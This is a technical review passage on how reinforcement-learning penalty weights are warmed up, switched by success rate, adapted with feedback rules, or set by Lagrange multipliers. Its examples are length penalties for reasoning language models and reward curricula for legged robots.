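Robotics researchers were using such warm-ups well before reasoning models existed. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained policies in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and then ran them on the real machine. The training cost contained a main objective, such as matching a commanded speed, and extra terms for things like joint torque. They multiplied the extra terms by a factor $c_j$ that grew with each training iteration $j$:

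$$c_{j+1} = c_j^{\,0.997}, \qquad c_0 = 0.3$$

Because $c_j$ is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger. The factor is 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.77 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The main objective kept its full weight throughout, so that the robot would learn to achieve it before learning to respect the constraints.

This warm-up never suspends the extra penalties, which start at 30 per cent of their final size. In the simplified example above, a penalty that finally requires a 30 per cent success rate would require 9 per cent at the start. The penalties rise on the same schedule however quickly the robot learns to walk. Hwangbo and colleagues suspected that many other rising schedules would work about as well.

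### Kimi k1.5 suspends its length penalty

Reasoning models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning goes on. The Kimi Team observed this while training the model that it describes in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The longer answers were more accurate, but they were also expensive to generate, so the team added a length reward. It compares each answer's length $\ell_i$ with the shortest and longest answers to the same problem:

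$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad F_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_i & \text{if answer } i \text{ is correct} \\ \min(0, \lambda_i) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If all the answers have the same length, $F$ is zero. If four answers have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, their values of $\lambda$ are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5. A correct answer receives its value in full, so it earns a bonus if it is shorter than the midpoint between the shortest and longest answers, here 3,500 tokens, and a penalty if it is longer. A wrong answer receives the same penalty above the midpoint but no bonus below it.

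The formula depends only on where each answer's length falls between the shortest and longest in the group. Answers of 1,000, 1,020, 1,040 and 1,100 tokens receive the same four values as answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, although the longest is only a tenth longer than the shortest. The pressure to shorten therefore does not ease as the answers become similar in length. The weight on $F$ still matters in the Kimi Team's own training, because its learning rule subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

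*Kimi k1.5* reports that, in preliminary experiments, the length penalty could slow the early phases of training. Training therefore starts without the penalty, then uses a constant one until the end. The paper calls this a gradual warm-up, although the penalty is introduced in a single step. Its description of the penalty does not include the update at which it starts or any measurement of the slowdown, so it provides little evidence that the delay helps.

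The same report's argument against using a critic also suggests why an early length penalty might do harm. The Kimi Team wanted the model to learn by trial and error within a single answer, making mistakes, noticing them and recovering. It left out a critic partly because a critic would mark a wrong step as bad even when the model later recovered. Recovering takes extra tokens, which add little accuracy while the model is still learning to do it. A length penalty at that point would discourage the habit before it became useful.

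### Rewarding length before penalising it

A designer can go further and pay the model for longer reasoning at first. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, did this in a method called BINGO. They used a small language model to sort the tokens of each answer into significant ones, such as numbers and steps in a derivation, and insignificant ones, such as filler. The insignificant tokens incurred a penalty from the start. The schedule applied to the significant tokens in wrong answers:

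$$F = \begin{cases} u\,L/L_{\text{ref}} & \text{while } u \ge \beta \\ -\alpha\,n\,L/L_{\text{ref}} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the number of significant tokens, $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in a reference answer, and $u$ is the recent slope of the model's accuracy. While $u$ is above the threshold $\beta$, a wrong answer scores higher if it contains more substantial reasoning. Once $u$ falls below $\beta$, extra reasoning lowers a wrong answer's score, and the penalty grows with $n$, the number of updates since the change.

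Rewarding long wrong answers could encourage an agent to write at length without solving anything. Liu and colleagues limit this risk by capping a wrong answer's total score at zero, while every correct answer scores above zero. Extra reasoning in a wrong answer can therefore only offset deductions.

Liu and colleagues justify the schedule using a curve $\mathrm{Acc}(L)$, the accuracy of answers of length $L$. They assume that accuracy rises up to some length $L^*$ and is flat beyond it. Under a constant penalty $\lambda$ per unit of length, the best length maximises $\mathrm{Acc}(L) - \lambda L$, so it lies where the slope of the curve equals $\lambda$, which is always below $L^*$. They conclude that a constant penalty makes the model stop reasoning too soon, while a schedule can first bring its answers to length $L^*$ and then shorten them with little loss of accuracy.

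The trouble is that the final penalty shortens the answers too. Take a curve with

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = 0.8 - 0.05\,(4 - L)^2$$

for lengths up to 4 thousand tokens. A constant penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens gives a best length of 3,000 and an accuracy of 75 per cent. A schedule that starts with a bonus and ends with a penalty of 0.1 leads to exactly the same best length and accuracy. If the penalty goes on rising to 0.3, the best length drops to 1,000 and the accuracy to 35 per cent. The proof that the schedule does at least as well as a constant penalty compares the two lengths under the schedule's final penalty, so with equal final penalties the advantage is zero.

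Long answers early in training could help if practice at them raised the whole accuracy curve, as practice at delegation raised the success rate in the earlier example. This seems to be the real reason for the schedule, but the mathematics leaves it out because it holds the curve fixed. The assumption that longer answers are more accurate also needs care, because wrong answers in the paper's data are usually longer than correct ones. This is probably because hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes. The relevant curve would show how accuracy changes when the model reasons for longer on the same problem.

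With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and PPO, BINGO scored 82.2 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 894 tokens per answer. PPO alone scored 81.4 per cent with 2,771 tokens. BINGO without the changing reward, but with the significance-based one, also scored 81.4 per cent, with 1,734 tokens. Removing the incentive for longer reasoning from that version lowered accuracy to 77.8 per cent and length to 1,400 tokens.

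The last comparison suggests that rewarding length on wrong answers protects accuracy. It does not show that the reward should come before the penalty, because no published variant is described as applying the late penalty from the first update. The changing length reward on its own scored 79.0 per cent, below PPO alone, so BINGO's good result depends on combining that reward with the rest of the method.

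### Alternating with and without a budget

A penalty suspended until the model is competent can still do harm once it is applied. The Kimi Team found that models trained under a rigid token budget often cut their reasoning short on hard problems even when allowed more tokens. In *Kimi K2.5*, the team calls this length overfitting and counters it with Toggle, which switches between two rewards every $m$ updates.

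In the unbudgeted phase, the model earns the ordinary task reward up to the maximum answer length. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it meets the condition

$$\overline{R} < \theta \quad \text{or} \quad \ell \le b$$

where $\overline{R}$ is the model's average score on that problem in the current group, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $b$ is the problem's token budget. The team sets each budget once, at the beginning of training, from a percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers.

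Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and the budget is 4,000 tokens. The model makes eight attempts, and the six correct ones are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 thousand tokens long. In the budgeted phase, the three shortest keep their reward of 1 and the three longest score 0, the same as the wrong answers. If only three of the eight attempts had been right, the average would be below the threshold and all three would keep their reward.

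The threshold applies the idea of a break-even rate to each problem separately. The model can reason at length on problems it usually fails while learning to be brief on those it usually solves. Toggle also doesn't favor short wrong answers over long ones, because all wrong answers score 0.

The Kimi Team tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and cut output tokens by 25 to 30 per cent on average with a negligible effect on performance. The model repeated fewer checks and wrote out fewer mechanical calculations. When the team trained the model only on mathematics and programming, its answers also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests that cover many other subjects.

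It is less clear that the alternation was responsible. Averaged over two phases, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 if it is within budget and, on problems above the threshold, 0.5 if it is over budget. A constant reward could give the same amounts. The learning rule in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so its expected update is proportional to the differences in reward. If the policy changes little during a phase, two alternating updates have almost the same total effect as two updates under the constant reward. Alternation can make much difference only if each phase lasts long enough for the model's behaviour to change.

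The account of Toggle includes no run with a constant budget or with this half-strength version. Toggle was meant to solve the problem that models trained under a rigid budget make poor use of extra tokens, but the account includes no test of whether the new model uses them better. The token savings show that the budgeted phases shorten answers without obvious damage, but a constant penalty might have done the same.

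### A model that stopped reasoning

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) report a much worse result with a length penalty. They trained language models to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus an amount proportional to its speed, and an incorrect one earned nothing. In one experiment, they added the length penalty from *Kimi k1.5* when training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Within 10 training steps, the model stopped writing any reasoning before its code, and its reward collapsed.

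Baronio and colleagues do not report whether they delayed the penalty in this run, as the Kimi Team recommended. Any delay must have been shorter than 10 steps, so the experiment is not evidence against delaying the penalty. It may well show what happens without a delay, though they did not compare runs with and without one.

The difficulty of the task and the learning rule probably both contributed. Even the stronger 32-billion-parameter model that Baronio and colleagues later used produced a correct kernel in only 11 per cent of its attempts before training, with eight rounds of revision per attempt. A weaker model presumably had many groups in which every kernel failed. The learning rule was GRPO. If four failed answers are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens long, Kimi's formula gives the first three 0 and the longest a penalty. GRPO then gives the three shorter answers an advantage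 of +0.58 each and the longest −1.73, whatever the penalty's weight. Under the Kimi Team's own learning rule, a small weight would have made this effect small.

A similar reward caused no such collapse in a different setting. Liu and colleagues tried Kimi's length reward as a baseline for BINGO, using PPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family. On MATH500, it shortened answers by 39 per cent compared with PPO alone and lowered accuracy by one point. Kimi's formula compares several answers to the same problem, but Liu and colleagues sampled only one, so they must have adapted it. The problems were also much easier for the model, whose accuracy was 63 per cent before training. These differences make it hard to attribute the collapse to the reward formula alone.

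The final Kevin model was trained without a length penalty. Its answers became shorter at first, then longer again as it attempted more sophisticated kernels. At step 30, Baronio and colleagues raised the maximum length from 16,000 to 22,000 tokens to allow for the longer answers. A schedule that tightened the limit as the model improved would have made the better kernels harder to produce.

### A penalty of one hundredth

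*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on wrong answers more systematically. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with 16 answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. An additional length penalty applied to wrong answers from the first step, and its weight varied between runs. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8 per cent and averaged 5,553 tokens.

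| Step | No penalty, first run | No penalty, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

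All three runs that penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Lee and colleagues conclude that this penalty makes collapse close to inevitable under GRPO. But one of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, and it ended with the lowest accuracy of the five. If the penalty made no difference and only one of the five runs survived, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that the survivor was one of the two without the penalty.

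They also compared a wider set of reward designs. All eight that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that penalised only correct answers or used a simple length threshold. This is stronger evidence, although the designs also differ in other ways. One of the eight subtracts 0.3 times the relative length from every answer, right or wrong, so its collapse doesn't show which part of the penalty caused it.

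There is also a problem with the formula for the sweep. As printed, the reward of a wrong answer is

$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_{\text{limit}}}\right)$$

which penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a weight of 0.01, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores −0.0088 and one of 6,000 scores −0.0027. That would encourage longer failures. The paper's explanation of the collapse assumes the opposite, a reward of $-\beta\ell$. If the experiments used the printed formula, the penalty opposed the shortening that it supposedly caused, and the brevity bonus on correct answers becomes the more likely culprit. If the formula is a misprint, the explanation may still hold.

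In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty pushes steadily but weakly towards shorter failures. In groups where every answer is wrong, the penalty is the only difference between scores, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies it. The same division keeps the advantages bounded, so Lee and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the advantages can grow without limit as the answers become similar in length. With two answers the advantages are always +1 and −1, and with 16 the largest possible value is $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87. But reducing the penalty's weight does not weaken the push in these groups, which would explain why a weight of 0.01 was no safer than 0.10. In these runs, 0.01 led to the earliest collapse of the three weights.

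BINGO seems to be a counterexample. Its penalty on wrong answers grows throughout later training. Liu and colleagues also tested it with GRPO, where it reached 79.4 per cent accuracy on MATH500 with 1,753 tokens, compared with 76.4 per cent and 2,533 tokens for GRPO alone. However, they reported selected checkpoints, including the one with the best validation accuracy. A good checkpoint does not rule out a later collapse, since every run in the sweep would have looked healthy at step 400.

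### Too early, or on the wrong answers?

Lee and colleagues never varied the penalty's starting time, so their sweep cannot show whether it came too early. But their results make an early start an unlikely explanation. The model could already solve 88.8 per cent of the test problems before training, far above any break-even rate for a penalty of 0.01, and it kept nearly all of that accuracy for 400 steps. A designer who waited for the model to be competent before applying the penalty would have applied it from the first step.

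The collapse also lowered the model's training reward. Excluding the reward for correct formatting, a correct answer could earn at most 1.3. The collapsed run without a penalty ended at 59.6 per cent accuracy, so its average reward was at most 0.77. The original model would have averaged 0.89 on the same problems even without a brevity bonus. The learning algorithm therefore moved the model to a policy that earned less reward, unlike in the inaction trap, where an agent earns more by giving up. Break-even arithmetic cannot predict such a failure, and raising the success rate before introducing the penalty may not prevent it.

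Testing the two explanations would take four kinds of run, combining a penalty on all answers or only on correct ones with a start at step 1 or step 600. The runs with the later start would have to continue to step 1,800, because the sweep's collapses began 600 to 1,000 steps after the penalty started. If they ended at step 1,200, they might look safe only because they had ended too soon. Each kind of run would also need several random seeds, because two runs with the same reward ended 25 points apart.

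For now, leaving wrong answers out of a length penalty under GRPO makes sense because it removes the incentive to give short wrong answers on problems the model cannot solve. The designer loses little, since a short wrong answer is no more useful than a long one. Lee and colleagues use this rule, along with a brevity bonus whose weight falls when accuracy drops.

### A constant limit and a repaired optimiser

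If the learning algorithm causes the collapse, fixing it might make a schedule unnecessary. *DLER* ("Doing Length pEnalty Right", NVIDIA, 2025) argues that simple length penalties hurt accuracy in earlier work because of flaws in the training, and that more elaborate penalties were not needed. It uses the simplest one, truncation, which cuts off any answer that exceeds a fixed limit and gives the unfinished answer no reward.

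They made three repairs. They normalised rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group. They let a single update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further, which keeps the model's output varied. They also filtered out problems on which every attempt receives the same reward, because these give no useful signal. With these changes, the constant limit cut answer length by more than 70 per cent, and accuracy was higher than with the earlier length-penalty methods they compared.

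Batch-wide normalisation addresses the weakness that makes tiny penalties dangerous in GRPO. In the earlier example of four wrong answers of 1 to 6 thousand tokens, the longest had an advantage of −1.60 even with a penalty of 0.001 per thousand tokens. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the whole batch, if that is 0.4, gives an advantage of only −0.0075. A small penalty weight then has a small effect, and warming the weight up gradually increases that effect gradually.

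Another advantage of truncation over a continuous penalty is that it stops pushing for shorter answers once every answer fits within the limit. A bonus for being shorter than the other answers in the group keeps rewarding further cuts. The threshold penalties tested by Lee and colleagues may have avoided collapse because they also stop rewarding cuts once answers are under the limit. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to a threshold having no slope almost everywhere, but GRPO does not use the slope of the reward. It compares the scores of sampled answers, and a threshold can separate those as sharply as a continuous penalty can.

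DLER's success is strong evidence that a length penalty need not always be delayed. But DLER started with models that had already learned to reason at length, and suspending the penalty is meant to protect models that have not. Truncation can remove the few successes these models would learn from, but it does not reward giving up, because it cannot make a failed short answer score higher than a failed long one.

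Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, but only one in ten of those solutions fits within the limit. The success rate under truncation is then 1 per cent. Without the limit, 81 per cent of groups of sixteen attempts contain at least one rewarded answer, and with it only 15 per cent do. The program can filter out the uninformative groups and update only on the remaining 15 per cent, but it has to generate more than five times as many answers to find as many useful groups as it would without the limit. A looser limit at the start would avoid that extra generation, even with a repaired optimiser. Finding out whether it would also produce a better final model would require training the same starting model with a constant limit and with a delayed one.

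## Adjusting the weights by measured progress

A designer who delays a penalty must decide when to introduce it. A step number is a poor guide because different runs reach different levels of skill by the same step. Lee and colleagues trained two runs with the same brevity bonus, and at step 800 accuracy was 87.0 per cent in one and 67.8 per cent in the other. Strengthening the bonus at that point might have suited the first run, but the second was already collapsing and needed a weaker bonus.

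A rule based on measured progress can set the weight differently in the two runs. The designer no longer has to guess how fast the agent will learn, but has to choose what to measure and how strongly the weight responds to it. A bad choice can ruin a run as thoroughly as a bad fixed schedule can.

### Switching a penalty on by success rate

The simplest rule applies a penalty only where the agent already succeeds. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, do this for the length of a language model's answers, in a method called GRPO-λ. They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on batches of 128 mathematics problems with 16 answers to each. The program ranks the 128 groups by their share of correct answers and applies a length penalty to the top fifth. In those groups, a correct answer of length $\ell_i$ scores

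$$1 - 0.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the group's correct answers, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer of average length scores 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.85. In the other four fifths of the groups, every correct answer scores 1. Wrong answers always score 0.

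When Dai and colleagues applied the penalty to every group, accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. With the ranking, accuracy was still stable at step 100. Averaged over five tests, GRPO-λ scored 83.4 per cent and used 47 per cent fewer tokens than the original model, which scored 81.9 per cent. The run that penalised every group also scored 81.9 per cent at an early checkpoint, but had dropped to 68.5 per cent by the step at which GRPO-λ finished.

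The ranking applies the penalty to the groups where it does the least harm, but it also removes the penalty from the other four fifths. No run penalised a random fifth of the groups to separate the two effects. If the harm depended only on the number of penalised groups, collapse would come after about 200 steps instead of 40, well beyond the 100 that Dai and colleagues discuss. But answers on one of the tests stopped shrinking at around 5,000 tokens, so the ranking probably does more than postpone the collapse.

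Under a ranking, a fifth of the groups receive the penalty however badly the model is doing, even if success in the best groups falls from 95 per cent to 30. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes fixed thresholds, which avoid this problem. It classes a question as easy if the share of correct answers reaches some value and as hard if the share falls to 1 minus that value. The designer can exempt hard questions from any length penalty, so if success dropped far enough on every question, all of them would become exempt.

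A group's success rate is a noisy measurement, but the noise does little harm in a rule of this kind because it makes the sharp threshold gradual. Suppose the penalty applies when at least 12 of 16 answers are right. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 65 per cent, the penalty applies on 29 per cent of visits to that problem. This share rises to 63 per cent when the true rate is 75 per cent, and to 92 per cent when it is 85 per cent.

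*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge program code, combines several conditions for applying a length penalty. The penalty is switched on only in certain phases of training, and then applies to an attempt only if the attempt scored at least 0.9, was long for its group, and at least a quarter of the group tied for the top score. The last condition protects rare successes on difficult problems. Of two runs continued from the same checkpoint, the one with this rule gave shorter answers and avoided a late fall in reward. In another run, keeping a penalty on continuously shortened the median answer from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, but also reduced the median number of turns from 10 to 7 and one measure of success from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent.

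### A penalty that follows accuracy

A switch has only two positions. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, adjust the weight a little after every training step. An answer of $\ell$ tokens scores $R - w_k\ell$, where $R$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and

$$w_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; w_k + \eta\,(a_k - a_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

Here $a_k$ is the accuracy on the current batch, $a_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference accuracy, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight responds. The penalty grows while accuracy is above the reference and shrinks while it is below.

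Suppose the weight $w$ and the rate $\eta$ are both 0.001, the values Su and Cardie used, and accuracy drops to 0.1 below the reference. Each step then subtracts $0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$ from the weight, so the penalty reaches zero in ten steps. Su and Cardie recommend choosing the two values so that this is possible. In general, the number of steps is $w/(\eta \times \text{shortfall})$, so with a shortfall of 0.02 the same penalty would take fifty steps to reach zero.

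Under the formula as written, a weight of 0.001 per token takes five points from a 5,000-token answer, while a correct answer earns only one point. If the weight stayed there, another thousand tokens of reasoning would be worthwhile only if they raised the probability of a correct answer from 0 to 1. It is therefore unsurprising that accuracy and length both collapsed around step 100 under a constant penalty.

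The adaptive rule raised the penalty weight to a high level by about step 50, returned it to zero by about step 100, and kept it near zero for the next 320 steps. Answers on the training problems shrank from 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, and at step 420 the model had lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy on the tests. A preset schedule with the same rise and fall might have done as well on this run, but the designer would have had to know its shape in advance.

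Reducing the weight to exactly zero matters because Su and Cardie used GRPO, under which even a tiny length penalty has its full effect on questions where the answers are all wrong or all right. This effect returns whenever a lucky batch raises the weight slightly above zero.

The rule was sensitive to both of its settings. The table shows the five combinations, all with a starting weight of 0.001.

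| Reference accuracy | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.001 | Weight at zero by about step 100; short answers, stable accuracy |
| 0.70 | 0.001 | Weight at zero within 10 steps; answers stayed relatively long |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | Weight rose until about step 120; collapse |
| 0.62 | 0.0001 | Weight fell too slowly when accuracy dropped; collapse |
| 0.62 | 0.01 | Weight jumped up and down; slow shortening, no collapse |

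With a reference of 0.70, the model was below the required accuracy from the start, so the rule removed the penalty before it had much effect. That failure wastes a run but doesn't damage the model. Setting the reference too low was worse. If accuracy fell steadily from 0.62 to 0.50 over 120 steps, the weight would have climbed from 0.001 to about 0.008. With accuracy 0.1 below the reference, the rule would then need more than 80 steps to remove the penalty, instead of ten, and the penalty would keep shortening the answers in the meantime.

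Getting the reference right is hard because the measurement is noisy. Su and Cardie took the value 0.62 from the first batch of 64 questions. Such an estimate has a standard error of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how closely the four answers to each question agree. A reference of 0.70, which made the rule nearly useless, was only 8 points higher. The same noise explains the jumps at the fastest rate, $\eta = 0.01$, where an ordinary sampling error moves the weight by 0.0003 to 0.0006 in one step, a large fraction of its starting value. Averaging ten batches would cut the error by a factor of about three, but the weight would then respond to progress measured, on average, several steps earlier.

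Accuracy can also fall because answers are too long. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks at an intermediate answer length in both mathematics and programming. Su and Cardie's rule relaxes the length penalty when accuracy drops, on the assumption that answers have become too short. If they are already longer than the best length, relaxing the penalty will lower accuracy further.

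Lee and colleagues avoid the fixed reference by comparing a moving average of accuracy with its value about 100 steps earlier. If accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more, the weight of the brevity bonus shrinks by 5 per cent. Otherwise it grows by 2 per cent, within limits of 0.01 and 0.50. This method needs no estimate of how accurate the model should be, but it can miss a slow decline. A model that lost 1.9 points every hundred steps would lose 19 over a thousand while the weight kept growing. The weight would also grow for a model whose accuracy had already collapsed to 60 per cent and stayed there, because the comparison would show no further drop.

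Under GRPO, reducing the weight from 0.50 to its lower limit of 0.01 also makes no difference on problems where every answer is correct. The one run that Lee and colleagues report went well. It reached 88.4 per cent accuracy and used 62 per cent fewer tokens than the original model, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. But the run also combined the changing weight with a shrinking length budget. Since one of their two runs with a constant bonus did not fail either, a single successful run is weak evidence for the feedback rule.

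### Putting a price on length

Often the designer knows what limit the agent should respect but not what penalty would enforce it. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that adjusts itself until the limit holds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price. If the agent's average cost $C$ must stay below a limit $d$, the program trains the agent on

$$R - \lambda\,(C - d)$$

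and raises the price $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit, lowers it when the cost is below, and never lets it go negative. At the right price, the agent has no reason to exceed the limit.

With the accuracy curve from the earlier example of a constant length penalty, a penalty of $\lambda$ per thousand tokens makes the best length $4 - 10\lambda$ thousand tokens. If the designer sets the limit at an average of 3,000 tokens, the penalty has to settle at 0.1. If training later changes the curve, the penalty changes to meet the same limit.

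*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reasoning models. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. An answer whose length $L$ exceeds the target $L_t$ loses $\lambda(L/L_t - 1)$, and *LEASH* then clips the total to between −1 and 1. After each step, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes by a small rate times the average of $L/L_t - 1$ over the batch. In one experiment the target was 4,000 tokens, the starting multiplier 0.1 and the rate 0.005. Answers averaged about 9,000 tokens at first, which is 125 per cent over the target, so the multiplier rose by about 0.006 per step and at that pace would have doubled in 16 steps.

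Li and colleagues introduced the clipping to prevent extreme rewards, but it also limits the length penalty to correct answers. A wrong answer already scores −1, the minimum, so the penalty can't lower its score further. This removes the incentive for short wrong answers. In another adjustment, answers under the target length earn no bonus, whereas the textbook formula would reward the model for being as brief as possible.

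They compared the adaptive multiplier with a penalty held at its starting value. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems and the average number of tokens.

| Model and target | Original | Constant penalty | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% / 15,727 | 31.5% / 6,635 | 33.9% / 5,873 |
| 4 billion, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% / 19,553 | 73.5% / 15,953 | 74.6% / 14,428 |
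| 4 billion, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% / 19,553 | 69.9% / 12,072 | 70.1% / 12,042 |

The adaptive penalty shortened the smaller model's answers by 62.7 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for the constant penalty, and accuracy was 2.4 points higher. On the larger model with the tighter target, the two penalties performed almost equally, and both lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. With the 12,000-token target, the constant penalty gave slightly higher accuracy on general science and knowledge questions, at 71.2 per cent compared with 70.4. Li and colleagues tried only one constant value for each setting, so a better-chosen constant might have closed the remaining gaps.

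None of the models met its target on these tests. The limit applies to the training problems, where the smaller model's answers ended at around 2,000 tokens, and competition problems need longer answers. The multiplier also responds only to length, so the penalty would continue to rise if accuracy fell while the answers were still too long. A designer who uses Leash needs to know in advance how short the answers can safely be.

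### Why the weight peaks too late

The smaller model's 2,000 tokens were half of what the target allowed, partly because the penalty applies to each long answer. The average therefore has to fall well below 4,000 before nearly every answer fits. A multiplier that adds up past violations also tends to overshoot, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explained in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) for agents with safety limits.

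The multiplier grows as long as the penalized quantity is above its limit, so it peaks just as that quantity returns to the limit, when the agent least needs more pressure. In the example with a target of 3,000 tokens, suppose the multiplier starts at zero and rises by 0.02 at each update for every thousand tokens over the target. The model starts at 4,000 tokens and, at each update, closes a tenth of the gap between its current length and the best length for the current multiplier. The multiplier peaks at update 14, just as the length passes 3,000, at 0.18, almost twice the 0.1 that would hold the length there. Answers keep shrinking to about 2,600 tokens at update 23, then lengthen again, and the cycle repeats with smaller swings.

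Su and Cardie's run with the low reference shows the same pattern. The penalty's weight peaked near step 120, just as accuracy fell to the reference, and by then the penalty was too large to remove in time. The example recovers because its model can lengthen its answers as easily as it shortened them, but a language model that has stopped reasoning may no longer produce long answers for training to reinforce.

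Stooke and colleagues borrowed their remedy, the PID controller, from industrial control. It calculates the weight from the current violation, the sum of past violations and the violation's rate of change. In the example, adding 0.2 to the weight for each thousand tokens currently over the target removes the overshoot. The weight is then 0.2 at the start, when the violation is largest, and falls towards 0.1 as the excess shrinks by a fifth at each update. In one of the published robot experiments, the weight and the constrained quantity both oscillated throughout training under the ordinary multiplier method. The PID version damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

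The rate-of-change term can help the controller respond before a violation occurs, but it also amplifies noise, because the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either. With 64-question batches like Su and Cardie's, the term would need heavy smoothing. *CSPO* (2026) criticizes PID control more generally for giving the designer more settings to tune.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated sum of violations grows rapidly if the first policy is far from meeting a tight limit, and replaces the sum with a weighted average in which older violations count for less. But the average also shrinks once the agent obeys the limit, even if the agent still needs the penalty to keep obeying. Oscillation remains a recognised problem, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement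 Learning* (2026). Newer controllers, such as the one in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), estimate disturbances and compensate for them, but that one has so far been tested only in simulation.

### Robots that carry a box together

Some tasks have a natural sequence of steps that a program can use to measure progress, instead of a single number such as accuracy or length. An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, trained four-legged robots with one arm to pick up a box, carry it to a target and release it, alone or in pairs. Unless the designer enforces the order of the steps, the robots tend to find shortcuts such as kicking the box to the target.

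An and colleagues divided the task into seven stages, numbered 0 to 6, from approaching the box to releasing it. Each stage has its own shaping rewards, which encourage the robot to reach the next one. If an episode ends in stage $i$, the program multiplies the weights of that stage's rewards by a constant $K$ and divides the weights of the other stages' rewards by $K$, within upper and lower limits. The weights do not change during an episode. Once a robot has completed the last stage in five episodes in a row, the program fixes the weights for the rest of training.

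The schedule can also go backwards. A robot that had learned to lift the box sometimes lost its grip and ended the episode at the beginning of the task, which strengthened the rewards for approaching and grasping again. Late in training, some robots that had learned to lower the box forgot how to lift it, and the rule restored the lifting rewards. A fixed timetable would have moved on to later rewards even if the robots had lost the earlier skill.

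In 500 simulated trials, a single robot succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time and a pair 90.3 per cent. On real hardware, the single robot succeeded in eight of nine trials. The pair succeeded in its first three trials but stalled in three more just before setting the box down, after the motion-tracking system lost its signal.

An and colleagues tested the changing weights on a simpler problem in which one robot moves its gripper to four points in turn. In one alternative, adapted from earlier work, each completed stage kept giving its maximum reward to encourage the robot to continue. Training stalled at stage 3 for about 3,000 iterations because the initial reward for the fourth stage was too small compared with the rewards from completed stages. On the single-robot carrying task, the earlier method stalled after stage 4 and never completed a delivery.

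The ablation shows that stage rewards need rebalancing, but not that the rebalancing has to follow the robot's progress, because no run changed the same weights at preset times. *DeliveryGym* (2026) contains a better-controlled comparison, though it schedules practice tasks rather than reward weights. Its agents do simulated delivery work, and the program periodically measures their weaknesses and selects practice to match. After 100 updates, these agents earned 10 per cent more than agents whose practice stayed fixed on their initial weaknesses and 14 per cent more than agents whose targets changed at random. All three groups had the same amount of targeted practice, so the advantage came from matching practice to the agents' current weaknesses.

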